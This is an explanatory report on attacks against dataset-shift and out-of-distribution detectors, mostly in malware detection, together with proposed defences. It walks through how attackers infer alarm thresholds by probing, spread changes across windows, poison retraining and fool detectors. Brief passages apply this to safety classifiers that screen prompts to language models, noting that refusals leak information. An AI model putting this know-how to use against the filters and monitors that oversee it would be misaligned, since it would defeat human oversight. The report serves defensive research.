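# How adversaries can exploit dataset shift detectors, and the defences proposed

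## What does a shift detector watch, and what happens when it raises an alarm?

A shift detector compares the data a deployed machine learning model receives with the data its developers built it on, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Operators need one because a model learns from past data, and new data may differ. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, gives examples of data that change over time, including data from fraud detection, network intrusion, financial markets, patients whose habits and health change, and factory machines that wear out. People who know what triggers the alarm can attack the detector by keeping their inputs below the threshold or by setting off the alarm on purpose. The operator can also misuse the warnings.

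Malware detection is a well-documented case. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained classifiers on those from 2013 and 2014, and tested them on later ones. It scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malware (100 is perfect). LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, scored 97.5 on apps held back from the training years, 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 onwards. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2 per cent to 64 per cent, while the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged stayed below 3 per cent. Scores were better for 2019 to 2022 than for 2018, so the decline was not steady. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained on 2013 apps alone, and LightGBM's score fell from 91.6 to 40.3 and then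 35.7. Both studies drew on the same app repository, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation.

All of this can go unnoticed while it happens, because missed malware prompts no immediate complaint and a company can only measure accuracy if it knows the right answers. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on updating malware classifiers, notes that true labels often arrive after long delays because establishing them takes so much work. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that up to 10,000 apps reach the Google Play Store each day, while an average company can examine about 80 samples a day by hand. Classifiers that screen prompts to a language model for harmful requests have the same problem. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that such a classifier could drop from 95 to 80 per cent accuracy without producing any error signal,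 and that a periodic check might find the problem only days or weeks later.

### Shift, drift and the parts of a detector

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was built on and the distribution of the data it receives in use. Concept drift is dataset shift that happens over time in a stream. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) write $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the distribution at time $t$ and define drift as a nonzero probability of observing two data points that follow different distributions. This definition covers sudden, gradual and seasonal changes.

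Specialists also distinguish virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, from real drift, in which the right answers change. Most of the detectors in this report use only inputs or model outputs, so they can miss real drift entirely. For example, if criminals take over the server from which an app downloads its instructions, the app can become malicious while its code stays the same, and a detector that examines code will find no change. Detectors that track a model's accuracy would work better, but the accuracy figures they need are generally lacking for malware, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). That leaves methods that work without labels, which Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) survey at length in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*.

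Every shift detector has four parts:

- reference data, the sample that the detector treats as normal;
- a window, the stretch of recent data that it examines at one time;
- a statistic, which turns the difference between the two into a number;
- a threshold, the value the number must pass before the alarm goes off.

Leong's monitor, a simple example, freezes the first 100 or 200 scores from the safety classifier as its reference. It compares them with a sliding window of the same number of recent scores, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (explained below). To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams in which nothing changed, recorded the highest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those peaks. In 86.8 per cent of the main test runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without it. With the 100-score window, the average detection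 delay was about 40 inputs. The change was large, mostly from a harmless reference to harmful prompts, so the result is a poor guide to subtle changes. The threshold was also sensitive to what had counted as normal. On the more varied traffic of a production system, the false alarm rate was 5.4 times higher unless Leong recalibrated.

The reference can stay fixed, grow as data come in, or slide along behind the window. A fixed reference becomes outdated as the data change in harmless ways. A sliding reference keeps up with the stream, but this means that data from a slow enough change can become part of the reference.

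### Judging one input

Some detectors take inputs one at a time and put a flag on each one that looks unfamiliar. CADE, a detector for malware that Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, describe, uses a neural network to convert each program into a short list of numbers, which one can picture as a position on a map. Training pushes programs of the same class together and different classes apart. The centre $c_y$ of class $y$ is the average position of its training samples, and a new input $x$ with position $z(x)$ lies at distance

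$$d_y(x) = \lVert z(x) - c_y \rVert .$$

*Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) takes the smallest of these distances as the measure of unfamiliarity. A raw distance means little when one class is compact and another sprawling, so Haque and colleagues rescale it within each class:

$$A_y(x) = \frac{\lvert d_y(x) - m_y \rvert}{\mathrm{MAD}_y},$$

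where $m_y$ is the median distance and $\mathrm{MAD}_y$ is the median absolute deviation, the typical departure from that median. They flag an app whose score exceeds 3.5. If the median distance is 2.0 and the typical departure 0.4, an app at distance 3.2 scores 3.0 and passes, while one at 3.6 scores 4.0 and gets a flag. Yang and colleagues describe a scaling by a multiple of the median distance instead, and take the lowest score over all classes, so that an input counts as out-of-distribution only if it fits none of them.

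Transcendent, the other detector they study, computes the share of a class's training samples that look at least as odd as a new input. It treats the input as more drifted when that share is low for the class the model predicts or high for some other class.

Flags of this kind cannot show that the mix of apps has changed. If malware goes from a tenth of submissions to half, every app may still be close to a familiar centre.

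### Comparing two samples

A detector has to compare whole batches of data to catch a change in the mix. Much current practice goes back to *Failing Loudly* (2018), in which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton complained that machine learning systems tend to fail silently. As a remedy, they proposed a statistical test of whether the reference distribution $p$ equals the incoming distribution $q$, given a sample from each. Images and programs have too many features to test directly with much success, so they tried several ways of condensing the data first. The best method overall runs both samples through the operator's existing classifier and uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test to compare the output probabilities class by class. It also takes the least extra work because the operator already has the classifier.

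The KS distance is the widest gap between two cumulative curves,

$$Z = \sup_{z} \lvert F_p(z) - F_q(z) \rvert ,$$

where $F_p(z)$ is the fraction of the reference sample at or below the value $z$, and $F_q(z)$ the same fraction for the window. Take a malware classifier that scores each app from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and an operator who compares the latest 100 scores with 100 reference scores. The numbers here are invented.

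| Score at or below | Reference | Window | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the gap is nowhere wider between these points, the KS distance is 0.21. Whether that sets off the alarm depends on how many false alarms the operator will put up with. For samples of size $n$ and $m$ and a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ per test, the usual large-sample threshold is

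$$\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}} .$$

With 100 scores on each side, the alarm threshold is 0.192 at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 0.230 at 1 per cent and 0.276 at 0.1 per cent. A value of 0.21 therefore raises an alarm at the 5 per cent setting but not at the other two.

Operators have good reason to choose the stricter settings. A detector that runs a fresh test every hour at 5 per cent will raise a false alarm about once a day, while at 0.1 per cent it does so about once in six weeks. But a stricter setting also lets larger changes through. Replacing a share of the window can widen the gap by at most that share, so if the window would otherwise match the reference exactly, someone could swap 19 of the 100 inputs for anything without an alarm at the 5 per cent setting, and 27 at 0.1 per cent. In practice, sampling noise can lower or raise these numbers. A bigger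 sample makes the detector more sensitive. With 1,000 scores on each side, the 5 per cent threshold drops to 0.061, but the window takes ten times as long to fill, which increases the detection delay.

Testing many features at once raises the thresholds further. Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 32 features and 100 inputs in each sample, the threshold for each feature rises from 0.19 to about 0.27.

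Their experiments on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, show how this limits detection. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the best KS-based method detected large shifts in 82 per cent of cases from 100 inputs and in 96 per cent from 1,000. For small shifts the figures were 14 and 40 per cent. When the experimenters altered only a tenth of the inputs, the method detected the change in a quarter of cases from 100 inputs and in only 66 per cent from 10,000.

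Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the counterpart of the KS distance for data with many dimensions. It starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and compares three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{ref},\text{ref})} + \overline{k(\text{win},\text{win})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{ref},\text{win})} .$$

MMD is close to zero when the reference and window come from the same distribution, because inputs then resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own. To set a threshold, the operator shuffles the two samples together many times and sees how large the value gets by chance. Because MMD compares all features jointly, it can detect a change in how two features are related. Hinder and colleagues point out that a feature-by-feature KS test misses such changes. However, MMD is slower,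 and in the image experiments it did no better overall than the set of simple tests.

An alarm from any of these tests indicates only that two samples differ, and the difference may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, largely because of how people had drawn the sixes, and judged it harmless. The operator also can't tell from a batch alarm which input caused it.

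### Adding up evidence over time

A batch test starts afresh with each window, so a weak but persistent change may never show up strongly enough in any one of them. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward. Let $p_0$ be the normal distribution of the data (normal in the everyday sense) and $p_1$ the distribution after the change. After each observation $x_n$ the detector updates

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

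and raises an alarm when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. An observation that fits the changed distribution better pushes the sum up, and one that fits the normal distribution better pulls it down, though never below zero, so a long quiet spell does not build up credit against a later change. Page devised the rule by rough reasoning and later authors proved its properties, according to *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020). Among detectors with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay, provided the designer knows in advance what the change will look like.

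*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives exact formulas for an idealised version in which the detector watches continuous random noise that acquires a steady drift of strength $\mu$ at some unknown moment. The mean time to a false alarm is $\frac{2}{\mu^2}(e^h - h - 1)$ and the mean detection delay is $\frac{2}{\mu^2}(e^{-h} + h - 1)$. With $\mu = 1$ and $h = 5$, false alarms come about every 285 time units and a real change takes about 8 units to detect. Raising $h$ to 7 increases the time between false alarms to nearly 2,200 units and the delay to only 12. This trade-off is far better than the KS test's, but it depends on a drift of fixed strength. If the drift is half as strong and false alarms still come every 285 units, the delay rises from 8 units to about 22, even for a detector tuned to the weaker drift.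 This is an obvious opening for an attacker who can choose the drift's strength.

### What follows an alarm

Attackers care about what follows a flag or an alarm, which depends on the system around the detector. The mildest response is to reject the prediction. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, studies models that abstain when their confidence is low, and warns that attackers can manipulate the confidence signal to hide errors or deny service. An attacker must avoid rejection to get a malicious file accepted, or provoke it to get a rival's legitimate file turned away.

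Yang and colleagues assume that an analyst inspects the $k$ most drifted samples and blocks any malware among them. A malware author must then both fool the classifier and stay out of the top $k$. A sample's rank depends on what else arrived that month, so an analyst who can handle 80 files a day has little protection against someone who submits a few hundred strange ones to push the malware down the ranking.

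When the alarm goes off, some systems switch to a fallback, such as a simpler rule or a slower manual process. If the fallback is weaker than the model or more expensive to run, an adversary has a reason to set off the alarm just to force the switch.

The last common response is retraining. In the scheme that Yang and colleagues study, the most drifted samples are added to the next training set with labels from a rough human check. Retraining can help a great deal, but much depends on which samples are chosen. With 400 apps labelled a month, one selection method tested by Kamol and colleagues reached an F1 of 70.5 on apps from 2018 onwards, while CADE reached 20.6. An attacker who hopes to corrupt the model can therefore get samples into the training set by making them look unusual.

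### When the change reacts to the detector

Much of the drift in these datasets comes from ordinary software updates, as developers add features and Google revises Android. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps moved further from their 2013 state than malware did. But malware authors also change their programs to evade detectors, and *DRMD* observes that malware adapts to look more like ordinary software. This kind of drift shrinks the difference that a detector measures.

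The usual performance figures assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the detector. An operator estimates the false alarm rate from data in which nobody is trying to cause an alarm, and the detection rate from changes that an experimenter chose without reference to the detector. Ramtin and colleagues note that classical analyses of change detection typically assume the adversary is unaware of the detection mechanism. The image experiments in *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, did include adversarial inputs, and the best KS-based method detected them in 83 per cent of cases from 1,000 inputs. However, the experimenters had designed those inputs to fool the classifier and did not try to hide them from the shift test. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct a shift that their tests miss, because condensing the data maps many different inputs to the same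 output. They guessed that such shifts would be very rare without an adversary, and said that they did not offer the method as a defence against one.

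## How can an adversary find out what will be flagged?

An attacker who wants to stay below a detector's threshold, or cross it on purpose, needs to know roughly where it is. The most useful facts to know are the detection method, the reference data, the threshold (or the false alarm rate used to set it), the window lengths, the retraining schedule, and the number of cases reviewers can inspect.

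The detection method determines what counts as unusual. CADE flags a file that is far from every familiar centre, but Transcendent may let it pass, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a disguise that works on one may fail on the other. An attacker who also has the reference data can run the detector privately and score an input before submitting it. With the threshold as well, the attacker can work out how large a change will pass. In the earlier example with 100 scores on each side, the threshold determined whether an attacker could swap 19 inputs or 27.

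An adversary who knows the window length can work out how thinly to spread a change so that no single window looks odd. The retraining schedule shows them when the system will learn from new data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that an attacker can fake a drift so that the model adapts to planted examples, or plant them during a real drift.

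Review capacity may be the easiest of the six to guess. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) estimate in *Learn to Adapt* that, with more than a million web samples arriving a day, labelling 0.01 per cent of them would take analysts eight hours. That is about 100 samples, close to the 80 a day cited earlier for an average company. If reviewers take only the 500 most drifted files, as in most of the experiments by Yang and colleagues, any file ranked lower gets through, however much it has drifted.

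### Levels of knowledge

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker relies on the system's responses or on an imitation of the system. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses these categories for attacks on malware classifiers, and they also apply to shift detectors.

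Labels such as "black box" can mislead readers about how much an attacker knows. Kuppa and Le-Khac use the term for a scenario in which the attacker doesn't know the classifier's architecture, the retraining intervals or the defences. But this attacker does know the distribution of the training data, the features and how the system computes them, and can also query the model and tamper with the training data. That is most of what an attacker needs to reconstruct the reference data. Apruzzese et al. (2022) observed that most papers on attacks against network intrusion detectors do not discuss how realistic their scenarios are.

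### Published methods and default settings

Papers on drift detection often publish their settings so that other researchers can repeat the experiments. If an operator copies those settings, an attacker can find them in the paper.

ADWIN, a widely used detector, is a good example. It keeps a window of recent values, usually the model's errors, splits the window into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than a set bound. *When to Retrain* (2026) runs it with a window of 500 and a parameter $\delta$ of 0.002, which expresses how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. For values between 0 and 1, the bound in ADWIN's original form is

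$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts and $n$ is their total. With 250 values in each half, the bound comes to 0.235. If the model normally gets 10 per cent of its inputs wrong, the error rate in the newer half can reach 33 per cent without an alarm.

Keeping $\delta$ secret would not help much. Across the five values tested, from 0.001 to 0.05, the bound only falls from 0.241 to 0.206, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. An attacker can therefore plan for the most sensitive setting and give up very little. Some implementations use a different bound that depends on the variance of the data, so the attacker would still have to find out which bound the operator uses.

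Papers sometimes report changes that their detectors missed. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), on forecasting cloud workloads, ran ADWIN with a $\delta$ of 0.05. ADWIN raised no alarms in 301 steps under a sudden drift that increased the monitored average by 5 per cent. After the paper's rescaling, that change is about 0.025, while the bound above is at least about 0.26 for 301 values. Neither paper covers the settings that commercial operators use, so an attacker who relies on published values would still have to guess those settings.

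### Similar data and surrogate models

An attacker without the reference data can often collect something close to it. Yang and colleagues describe information about well-known malware families and harmless software as semi-public. They also assume that defenders take recent samples from shared intelligence platforms, where anyone, including an attacker, can upload files.

With such data the attacker can train a surrogate model, a private imitation of the target. The attacker tests altered inputs on the surrogate and submits the ones that pass, hoping the real system will make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker a random tenth of the training data to build surrogates of both the classifier and the drift detector.

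An attacker can use a simple surrogate model to imitate the target. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* used logistic regression, one of the simplest models, to prepare attacks on seven other kinds of classifier, including random forests and neural networks, with apps dating from 2008 to 2020. As the gap between the training year and the test year grew, the attacks succeeded more often in some configurations, but not all. The test favoured the attacker because the surrogate learned from the same training data as its target. The experimenters also altered lists of features rather than building working apps, so some of the successful disguises may be impossible to produce in practice.

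An adversary can use a surrogate detector to learn which inputs look unusual, but not where the operator has set the threshold, what is in the current window or how many reviewers are on duty. The surrogate also goes out of date when the operator retrains.

### What a visible response gives away

An attacker can try to learn what will be flagged from how the system responds. Obvious signs include a rejected file, a payment that goes to a human reviewer, and an application that takes three days when others take three seconds.

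*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that a model's final decision is enough to attack it. The method starts with a heavily altered input that the model already misjudges, then reduces the alteration step by step, keeping only the steps that leave the model still wrong. The paper also applies the method to two Clarifai algorithms whose inner workings were hidden from the attacker.

An adversary can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose a bank sends every payment above a secret limit to a reviewer, and a customer knows only that the limit is between €0 and €10,000. A payment of €5,000 rules out half of that range, whether or not the bank flags it. If the customer keeps choosing the midpoint of the remaining range, they will know the limit to within €10 after ten payments.

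Information theory puts a number on this. If the probability of a flag is $p$, the response carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is one full bit when a flag and a pass are equally likely, and only 0.08 bits when one input in a hundred gets a flag. Honest customers therefore learn almost nothing about the limit from having their payments accepted, while an attacker who aims each probe at the middle of the remaining range learns as much as a yes-or-no answer can carry. A refusal from a filter on a language model gives information away in the same manner.

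Real inputs have many features, and the attacker has to find out which to change and by how much. *ADBA* (2024) points out that the attacker can do this without finding the exact location of the boundary. To compare two ways of altering an image, the attacker can apply each separately at the same strength, and if only one fools the model, that one is better. *Blacklight* (2020) reported that the most efficient attacks of the time needed thousands of queries to produce one adversarial input. Systems that return a numerical score are easier to attack than those that return only a decision, because the attacker can use the scores to estimate how to change the input.

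### The risk of being caught while probing

Sending thousands of queries is a problem for an attacker if someone is watching. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that security systems log queries and can slow down or cut off a suspicious user. The number of flagged queries may then matter more to the attacker than the total number of queries.

In the bank example, the halving strategy can trigger up to ten referrals. A customer who can risk only two would raise the payment in large steps until the first referral, then go up from the last accepted amount in steps of €10. This takes at most 45 payments if the customer chooses the large steps well. A customer who can risk only one referral has to start at the bottom and go up €10 at a time, which may take 999 payments. Penalising flags can therefore make probing much slower, but it can't stop a patient attacker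 who can easily produce many accepted inputs.

The pattern of queries can also reveal an attack. *When Not to Classify* (2017) notes that random queries are likely to be extreme outliers, which makes them easy to spot. More careful probing can be spotted because it produces many nearly identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes storing each user's recent queries and reporting an attack when too many of them are close together. It also suggests waiting for a random number of further queries before banning the user, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection. *Blacklight* reports that its own defence detected one family of decision-based attacks after fewer than 40 queries on average. Both defences came from work on neural networks for images, and traffic or payment data may contain more harmless repetition.

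Attackers can also probe quietly. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) uses change-point detection, which is closely related to the defender's own tools, to find the features a network intrusion detector is most sensitive to, without direct access to the system.

Batch alarms reveal much less than flags on single inputs. Outsiders seldom see these alarms, though a sudden change in how the system treats familiar inputs may suggest that the operator has retrained the model or switched to a fallback. Each probe also takes a whole window. With a window of 100 inputs, an attacker who could see every alarm would need about seven windows to find the largest number of inputs they can replace without triggering an alarm, using the halving strategy. Noise from other people's inputs would increase the number of windows needed. With a sliding reference,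 the probes also change the limit during the search.

### Attackers who do not know that the target has drifted

Most experiments give the attacker some of this knowledge. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, made an early study of an attacker who has none and can't tell that drift has already weakened the target. They took several years of network traffic from an organisation with more than 300 computers, altered the malicious packets in ways a real attacker could, and compared how well intrusion detectors caught the altered and original versions. Their two case studies, one covering 8 days and the other 4 years, included 48 detectors.

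The alterations lowered the detection rate under drift, but some made attacks easier to detect. This can happen when a detector is so outdated that it misses the original attack, because altering the attack then risks detection for no benefit. An attacker who knew about the drift would have left the traffic unaltered. Apruzzese and colleagues call the combined effect of drift and evasion an open problem. They attacked intrusion detectors, not shift detectors, but an attacker trying to stay below a shift detector's alarm threshold would face the same uncertainty. If ordinary drift has already brought the statistic close to the threshold, a change that would normally pass could set off the alarm.

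### Criminal testing services

Malware authors have long paid for a way to probe defences without alerting anyone. Scan4You, which ran from at least 2009 until 2016, charged hackers a fee to find out whether antivirus software would detect their files. It had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, but Scan4You promised its customers that it would not. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops in the United States. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit used to infect more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You into the toolkit.

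A federal jury in Virginia convicted the operator, Ruslans Bondars, of three offences in May 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. The judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison.

The trade was still active on 27 May 2025, when American authorities working with the Dutch and Finnish police seized four domains and a server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* explains that the sites offered scanning and crypting (using software to make malware hard to detect), so a criminal could disguise a file, test it and try again. The American page does not name the scanning service, but the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* identifies it as AVCheck, one of the largest of its kind. The Dutch police also set up a fake login page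 to warn off its users. Security.NL's *Nederlander aangehouden wegens scandienst voor malware-ontwikkelaars* reported that in early 2026 police at Schiphol airport arrested a 33-year-old Dutchman on suspicion of offering a scanning service to malware developers. That inquiry grew out of the AVCheck investigation.

These cases concern malware scanners, not statistical shift detectors. They show that criminals will pay to learn what a defence will flag, and that they can test privately at scale when anyone can buy the defence. A shift detector is harder to copy because its reference data and current window exist only on the operator's system.

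There is much less evidence of attacks on shift detectors themselves. Kuppa and Le-Khac cite an intruder who tried to change values at a water treatment plant to dangerous levels, but the intruder used the plant's control panel and did not have to get data past a shift detector. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier work that attacked malware drift detectors as theirs did.

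## Can a single input be made to look familiar?

An attacker who has learned roughly where the threshold lies still has to get a harmful input past the detector. If the detector takes its score from a neural network, a change to the input too small for a person to notice is often enough.

A single input can be made to look familiar in large part because it has so many features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and the smallest step most screens show is 1/255. Suppose that raising any one value from 0 to 1 would move the detector's score by 0.1, up for some values and down for others. If someone shifts every value up or down by one step at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If they instead shift every value in the direction that makes the image look more familiar, the effects add up to 1.2, about 55 times as much.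 Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly for small changes, and an attacker with a copy of the network can correct the directions after each small step.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) note in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that networks can also assign very high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training set. A detector that treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity will mistake these inputs for familiar ones.

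The attacker usually has two aims, since the classifier must give the wrong answer and the detector must not flag the input. Write $f$ for the classifier, $s$ for the detector's score (higher for less familiar inputs) and $\tau$ for the threshold. For a malware file $x$, the attacker needs a change $\delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta) = \text{harmless} \quad \text{and} \quad s(x+\delta) < \tau .$$

An attacker sometimes needs to fool only the detector. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo of a mailbox that reaches a traffic sign classifier. The classifier can only answer with a traffic sign, so it will be wrong if the detector accepts the mailbox. Fooling the detector may not be enough with a malware file, because the classifier can label it correctly. If the file looks like familiar malware, the detector raises no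 flag but the classifier catches it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether detectors flag images altered only to fool a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the detectors flagged 4 to 13 per cent of these images, at a setting where they flagged 5 per cent of unaltered ones. An attacker who fools the classifier with changes this small needs almost no extra effort to evade the detectors.

### Early results on images

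Chen and colleagues then attacked the detectors themselves. They changed each pixel value by at most one brightness step (1/255), making unfamiliar images look familiar and familiar images look unfamiliar. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores 50 per cent.

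The attack cut the score of the best existing method on CIFAR-10 from 98.6 to 34.3 per cent. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the method accepted 4 per cent of unfamiliar images before the attack and 99 per cent afterwards. Traffic signs were much harder to attack, and the same method still scored 97.2 per cent on them.

Their defence, ALOE, trains the network on the worst altered images that the training procedure can find:

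$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}} \max_{\delta}\left[-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}} \max_{\delta} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, U\big).$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the set of familiar images and $D_{\text{out}}$ is a large collection of other images. The first term is small when the network classifies a familiar image correctly even after the attacker's worst alteration. The second term is small when the probabilities for an unfamiliar image stay close to $U$, an even spread over all classes, however the attacker alters it. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

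ALOE, combined with an existing detection score, had an AUROC of 92.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 under attack, with no loss on unaltered images. But at the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, it accepted 42 per cent of altered unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, its AUROC under attack was only 66.6 per cent.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that tests like these were too easy. They allowed each value to change by up to eight brightness steps and said the images still looked the same to a person. They also objected that some earlier papers had attacked the classifier and then measured the detector. One defence, OSAD, had an AUROC of 81.3 per cent when they attacked its classifier and 54.4 per cent when they attacked the detector directly.

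They proposed a new detector, ATD, which uses a separate network to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This network works on features from a model already trained to resist small changes. It trains on altered versions of real images, both familiar and unfamiliar, and on unfamiliar features produced by a generator. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for ATD and three alternatives. ViT is a large image model with no special defence, and HAT is a defence borrowed from image classification.

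| Detector | No attack | Only unfamiliar images altered | Both kinds altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Mahalanobis score | 99.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ALOE, confidence score | 84.3 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT, OpenMax score | – | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The middle column is the closest to a real evasion attempt, because an attacker controls only their own inputs. Every earlier method did worse than guessing when both kinds of input were altered. The experimenters also used a stronger attack on ATD than on the other methods, with 100 steps of adjustment instead of 10. When they prepared the changes on other models, ATD's AUROC stayed between 86.5 and 92.8 per cent even with both kinds of input altered, so an attacker without a good copy of the detector would do much worse.

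### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried other ways to keep the score steady. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) pushes familiar and unfamiliar inputs towards separate stable points, so that the effect of a small change fades. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its defence's results over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. That average can make a defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker would pick whichever attack works best.

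Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose ROSS, which an operator can add to an existing model without retraining it. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an input, scores each with an ordinary detector, and computes the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ and the typical departure from it, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$. Scores for unfamiliar inputs tend to jump around more. The final score, which is higher for more familiar inputs, is

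$$S = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right),$$

where 95 per cent of familiar validation images have a median score above $S_{95}$. Take $S_{95} = 0.80$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and two images with a median of 0.90. If the typical departure is 0.01, the final score is 1.40, but if it is 0.10, the score is only 0.95.

On CIFAR-10, under an attack of eight brightness steps that makes unfamiliar images look familiar, the detectors had AUROCs of 3 to 20 per cent without ROSS and 51 to 59 per cent with it. The improvement is large, but the result is only slightly better than guessing, and at the usual threshold the detectors with ROSS still accepted 82 to 94 per cent of the unfamiliar images. More noise gives more protection up to a point, but it makes detection worse on ordinary inputs. For one detector, raising the noise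 level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUROC under attack from 19 to 54 per cent and lowered it on unaltered images from 91 to 85 per cent.

These attacks targeted the underlying detector's score, not the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, using five noisy copies and four brightness steps, and found this attack weaker than the standard one. That is a brief test for a defence that depends on noise, and they accept that stronger attacks may require a specially trained detector such as ALOE.

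### What a certificate guarantees

Tests can only show that the attacks someone tried have failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the result. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reports that randomised smoothing has so far scaled best to large models and datasets. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and goes by the average result. *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius as

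$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(E_0) - \Phi^{-1}(E_1)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $E_0$ a cautious estimate of the leading class's share, $E_1$ a cautious estimate of the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the radius is 0.32. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small image by one brightness step makes a change of length 0.22, which the certificate covers. Eight steps make a change of length 1.74, far outside it.

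A certified classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer after any permitted change to an input, but that answer may be wrong. The classifier in the earlier example could be certified to call the mailbox a stop sign. Certifying a detector requires proving a limit on how familiar an unfamiliar input can look after any permitted change. Research on this goes back at least to 2020, when Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein published a paper on certified detection that Chen and colleagues cite.

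Some newer certificates give a weaker guarantee, which holds with high probability over typical inputs rather than for every input. This is less useful against an attacker, who can look for the exceptions. Certificates that cover only small changes also suit malware poorly, because a malware author can add a lot to a file as long as the program still runs.

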